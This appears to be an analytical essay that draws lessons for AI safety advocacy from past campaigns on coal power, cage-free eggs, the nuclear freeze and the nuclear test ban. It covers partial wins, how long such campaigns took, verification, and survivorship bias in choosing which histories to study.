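The most effective alternative was the Sierra Club's campaign against coal power, which was already under way when the bill failed. The environmental group had been fighting new coal power stations since the early 2000s in what became known as Beyond Coal. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg gave it $50 million, which helped it oppose existing plants as well. Its lawyers and volunteers argued before state regulators that old plants were unhealthy and too expensive to keep. Coal supplied about 45 per cent of American electricity in 2010 and about 16 per cent in 2023.

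The campaign deserves credit for only part of that fall. Shale gas had become very cheap, and Skocpol reports that by 2012 experts already considered it the main reason American emissions were falling. Beyond Coal often targeted plants that were losing money anyway. No similar trend is making frontier AI less attractive to the companies that build it.

Climate campaigners improvised other alternatives to legislation. In late summer 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House against Keystone XL, a planned pipeline to carry Canadian oil to the United States. Barack Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015, Donald Trump revived it, and the company gave up in 2021 after Joe Biden cancelled its permit. Students also asked their universities to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. By 2021, institutions with total assets of about $40 trillion had promised to sell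 at least some of their fossil fuel shares, though other investors could buy them. These campaigns brought many young people into the movement, but their effect on emissions is hard to detect.

Governments other than Congress also acted. California opened its own carbon market, and the Obama administration wrote a rule limiting emissions from power stations under an existing law. Skocpol had warned that such rules would not last without support in Congress. The Supreme Court suspended this one in 2016, and it never took effect. (Power companies met its 2030 target about a decade early, mostly because gas, wind and solar had become cheap.)

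Skocpol urged campaigners not to abandon national legislation for local organising, and thought another serious attempt might be possible after 2016. In August 2022, twelve years after the Senate gave up on cap and trade, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which set aside about $370 billion for clean energy and other climate measures. It had no emissions cap and no payments to citizens. Democrats passed it without Republican votes by using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. The procedure covers only measures that affect taxes and spending. In July 2025 Republicans used it to end the subsidies for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar.

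AI safety advocates could not easily copy this. A limit on training runs is neither a tax nor a subsidy, so it would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. A law passed with only one party's votes may also be repealed once the other party wins power.

### Farm-animal advocates and the egg industry

American farm-animal advocates were already pursuing two alternatives to federal legislation before they asked Congress for a law on hens. Most egg producers kept hens in wire cages that gave each bird less floor space than a sheet of paper. Advocates asked voters to ban such practices through ballot measures, and companies to stop buying from farms that used them. In 2008, 63 per cent of California's voters approved a measure that required farms, from 2015, to give hens room to turn around and spread their wings.

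In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States and the egg producers' trade association agreed to seek a federal law that would phase in larger cages. The producers wanted one national rule in place of many state ones, much as technology companies do now. In return, the Humane Society suspended ballot campaigns in Washington and Oregon. Beef and pork producers opposed the bill because they feared Congress would regulate them next. Congress never passed the bill, and the agreement lapsed in 2014.

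The advocates went back to the companies. McDonald's promised in September 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and most other large American food companies soon made similar promises. By the campaign groups' count, companies have made more than 2,000 cage-free pledges worldwide and kept nearly nine in ten of those due by 2023. That rate overstates the companies' compliance because it leaves out many of the largest American grocers, which had chosen deadlines of 2025 or later. Kroger, for instance, replaced its promise of only cage-free eggs by 2025 with a target of about 70 per cent by 2030. Still, the share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 4 per cent in 2010 to about 40 per cent, or more than 100 million birds, in 2024.

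State laws account for part of the rise. California's voters went further in 2018 and banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, wherever the farm was, and several other states passed similar laws. Companies that had already pledged to change had less reason to oppose these laws, which stopped competitors from undercutting them with cheaper eggs. The hens that benefited also got more than they would have under the failed federal bill, which would have kept them in cages. Some advocates had opposed the bill for this reason, and in this case refusing the compromise turned out well.

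The pledges companies kept were fairly cheap to meet. Cage-free eggs cost somewhat more to produce, and restaurants can pass that cost on to customers. Companies have mostly failed to meet similar pledges about chickens raised for meat, where healthier, slower-growing breeds add more to the cost. AI companies have done something similar, publishing safety plans while dropping or weakening promises to stop.

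### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 the arms control expert Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple enough to print on a ballot paper, and it gained support when officials in Ronald Reagan's administration talked about winning a nuclear war. About a million people rallied for a freeze in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, nine states that together had more than a third of the national electorate voted on the proposal, and eight approved it.

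No binding nuclear freeze followed. In May 1983 the House passed a resolution that left the United States and the Soviet Union to decide when and how to freeze. A week later Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and in November the Senate rejected the resolution. Maar argues that many politicians had adopted a popular idea without being committed to it, and weakened it.

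The White House also fought back skilfully. One of its staff advised adopting the movement's language to "win the propaganda battle". *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) describes how advisers used abortion and school prayer to draw religious supporters away from the secular activists who ran the campaign. In March 1983 Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield, which seemed to offer safety without an agreement with Moscow.

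The freeze movement had no good response when its proposal stalled. It tried to unseat Reagan in 1984 and failed, then shrank and merged with an older peace group. California's campaigners had spent about $2 million on advertisements in 1982, and one activist complained that this had not built local networks able to produce a hundred letters at short notice. Skocpol made much the same criticism of the climate coalition thirty years later. After 1984 some activists turned to boycotts of weapons companies. *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, published by the advocacy group NuclearBan.US, suggests that this pressure helped bring about the disarmament that followed, but the timing is weak evidence that one caused the other.

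#### The dispute over its influence

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty.

Wittner makes the case for the movement in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, using interviews with Reagan's officials. The administration first proposed removing the missiles in 1981, and these officials linked the proposal to antinuclear feeling in Europe. Some of them said the administration had expected Moscow to refuse. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that the government needed a credible arms control policy to get Congress to fund weapons. Gorbachev broke the deadlock in February 1987 by agreeing to negotiate over these missiles separately from the American missile defense shield, and Wittner says antinuclear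 activists had advised him to do so.

Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The arms build-up continued, and the movement had weakened considerably before the 1984 election. Reagan had also favoured abolishing nuclear weapons as early as 1945, and believed that building more would lead both sides to negotiate deep cuts. Peterson adds that former members wrote much of the movement's history.

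Congress's funding of the MX missile fits both accounts. Maar takes the vote as proof that congressional support for a freeze was mostly rhetoric, while Wittner points out that Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 missiles Reagan wanted. Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, credits the movement, opposition politicians and arms control talks, which seems the most reasonable reading. McFarlane and his colleagues were remembering events long afterwards, but they had little reason to flatter people they had worked hard to defeat. However, the protests peaked years before the treaty, and the breakthrough came only under a new Soviet leader.

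The cuts went further than the campaign had asked. A freeze would have left both arsenals as they were, but the two countries' combined total fell from about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. In *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026), the sociologist David Meyer calls the outcome both less and more than most activists had imagined. Many activists never felt they had won. They had failed to keep new American missiles out of Europe in 1983 and, as an article in The Nation recalls, did not recognise their wider influence on the negotiations. The AI campaigners of 2026 may find it just as hard to tell whether they are succeeding. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

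### Scientists and the test ban

In the late 1950s many scientists campaigned for an end to all nuclear tests, and the chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from more than 11,000 of them. Negotiations stalled over verification, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets feared the inspectors would spy. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

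The scientists had expected their expertise to carry weight, but their opponents had experts too. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, argued that national security depended on nuclear weapons. According to the abstract of a historical study of this dispute, quoted by a reader of Leicht's essay on AI policy, the campaigners found that they had to uphold nuclear deterrence to have any influence. Equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban was workable or useful, which weakened the treaty and damaged the public's view of scientists as objective.

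AI researchers run the same risk. Their warnings did much to alarm Congress in September 2026, but politicians who would rather not act can find well-qualified experts who disagree. Safety advocates who want to be heard may also feel pressure to accept the race with China as a starting point, as the test-ban scientists accepted deterrence.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, which also removed much of the pressure for a full ban. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. This is good evidence for the fear that a partial win can relieve public concern without stopping the activity.

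Some scientists tried to remove the original obstacle. Kemper notes that test-ban campaigners in the 1980s recognised that they had to convince the American government that each side could check whether the other was complying. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, under a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Governments signed a complete ban ten years later, though the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. Research on monitoring AI chips could play a similar role, and scientists can start it before any government wants a treaty.

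### How far the comparison with AI holds

All of these campaigns took years to get results. The starting dates in the table are rough, and crediting each result entirely to the campaign is generous.

| Campaign | Starting point | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Pauling's petition, 1957 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 6 |
| Nuclear freeze | Forsberg's proposal, 1980 | INF Treaty, 1987 | 7 |
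| Cage-free eggs | McDonald's pledge, 2015 | Pledge met in its American restaurants, by early 2024 | 8 |
| Federal climate law | Climate Action Partnership, 2007 | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 15 |

If the campaign for binding AI rules began in earnest in 2023 and took as long as the earlier movements did, it would get its first comparable result between 2029 and 2038. Even 2029 is too late for an advocate who expects superintelligence by 2028. Meyer, who has studied protest movements for decades, concludes that "All victories take forever." Laws can come faster, though, and Britain's Climate Change Act passed three and a half years after Friends of the Earth began its campaign.

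#### The value of a partial win

A hen that leaves its cage is better off even if millions stay in theirs, but partial progress does less to solve climate change. Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, a reply to Skocpol, argued that partial reforms helped people in health care but help much less with a problem that gets harder to solve the longer governments wait. Even so, every tonne of carbon left in the ground reduces warming a little.

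With AI, the value of a partial win depends on how one thinks a catastrophe would happen. If a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, persuading nine out of ten developers to stop gives far less than nine tenths of the protection of stopping all ten. It could still gain time, especially if the last one were far behind. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt that a few extra months of safety work inside a company would reduce the risk should therefore value partial wins much more than MIRI does.

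#### Few companies and two governments

Egg campaigners could pressure hundreds of companies one at a time. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, which makes them easier to watch and regulate. But a developer that stops training gives up the next version of its main product, while a restaurant that switches to cage-free eggs still sells the same breakfast. Developers also have no ready substitute, whereas egg buyers had cage-free eggs and power companies had gas.

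The nuclear campaigns are a closer match because two rival governments held most of the weapons. Peterson points out that Reagan faced domestic opposition, while Soviet leaders could keep building weapons without facing any. AI advocates have the same difficulty with China, where they cannot organise voters or march on a company's headquarters. The freeze movement overcame this problem only by luck, when Gorbachev came to power and wanted an agreement. Technical work on verification depends less on luck, because a government that wants an agreement for its own reasons will need a way to check compliance.

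#### Whether people need to see the harm

Leicht worries that AI may do little visible damage before it does an enormous amount. Measurable harm from nuclear test fallout made the test ban easier to win. Yet the freeze movement filled Central Park because people feared what might happen, when no country had used a nuclear weapon in war for 37 years. Publishers brought out more than a hundred books on nuclear fear between 1980 and 1982, and in 1983 nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

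Visible harm was not enough to win the climate movement a major law quickly. Hurricane Sandy devastated parts of the East Coast just before the 2012 election, and some environmentalists thought politicians would have to act. Skocpol replied that severe weather alone would not push global warming to the top of the national agenda. Congress took almost ten more years to pass a major climate law.

So Leicht probably overrates the need for early damage, at least for building a mass movement. But AI campaigners do have a harder task than the freeze campaigners had, because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas most people in 1982 had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

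#### The movements that left no history

People still write about these four movements partly because they were large or won something. In their evaluation of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author admitted a similar bias, since the eight British campaigns they used for comparison were all well known and relatively successful. As an invented example, suppose a hundred movements see their main bill stall. Ten become famous, and six of those later win something important, as do four of the ninety that people forget. The real success rate is 10 per cent, but anyone who studies only the famous movements will find 60 per cent.

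This bias also affects the most useful pattern in the four histories. Beyond Coal and the cage-free campaigns were already running when the national bills failed, and both have clearer results than anything the climate and freeze movements improvised afterwards. That supports preparing a fallback early, but it rests on only two successes, and some forgotten movement may have prepared just as carefully and failed. Both campaigns also asked companies to give up something they could replace at modest cost, so their success may owe as much to cheap gas and affordable cage-free eggs as to early preparation.
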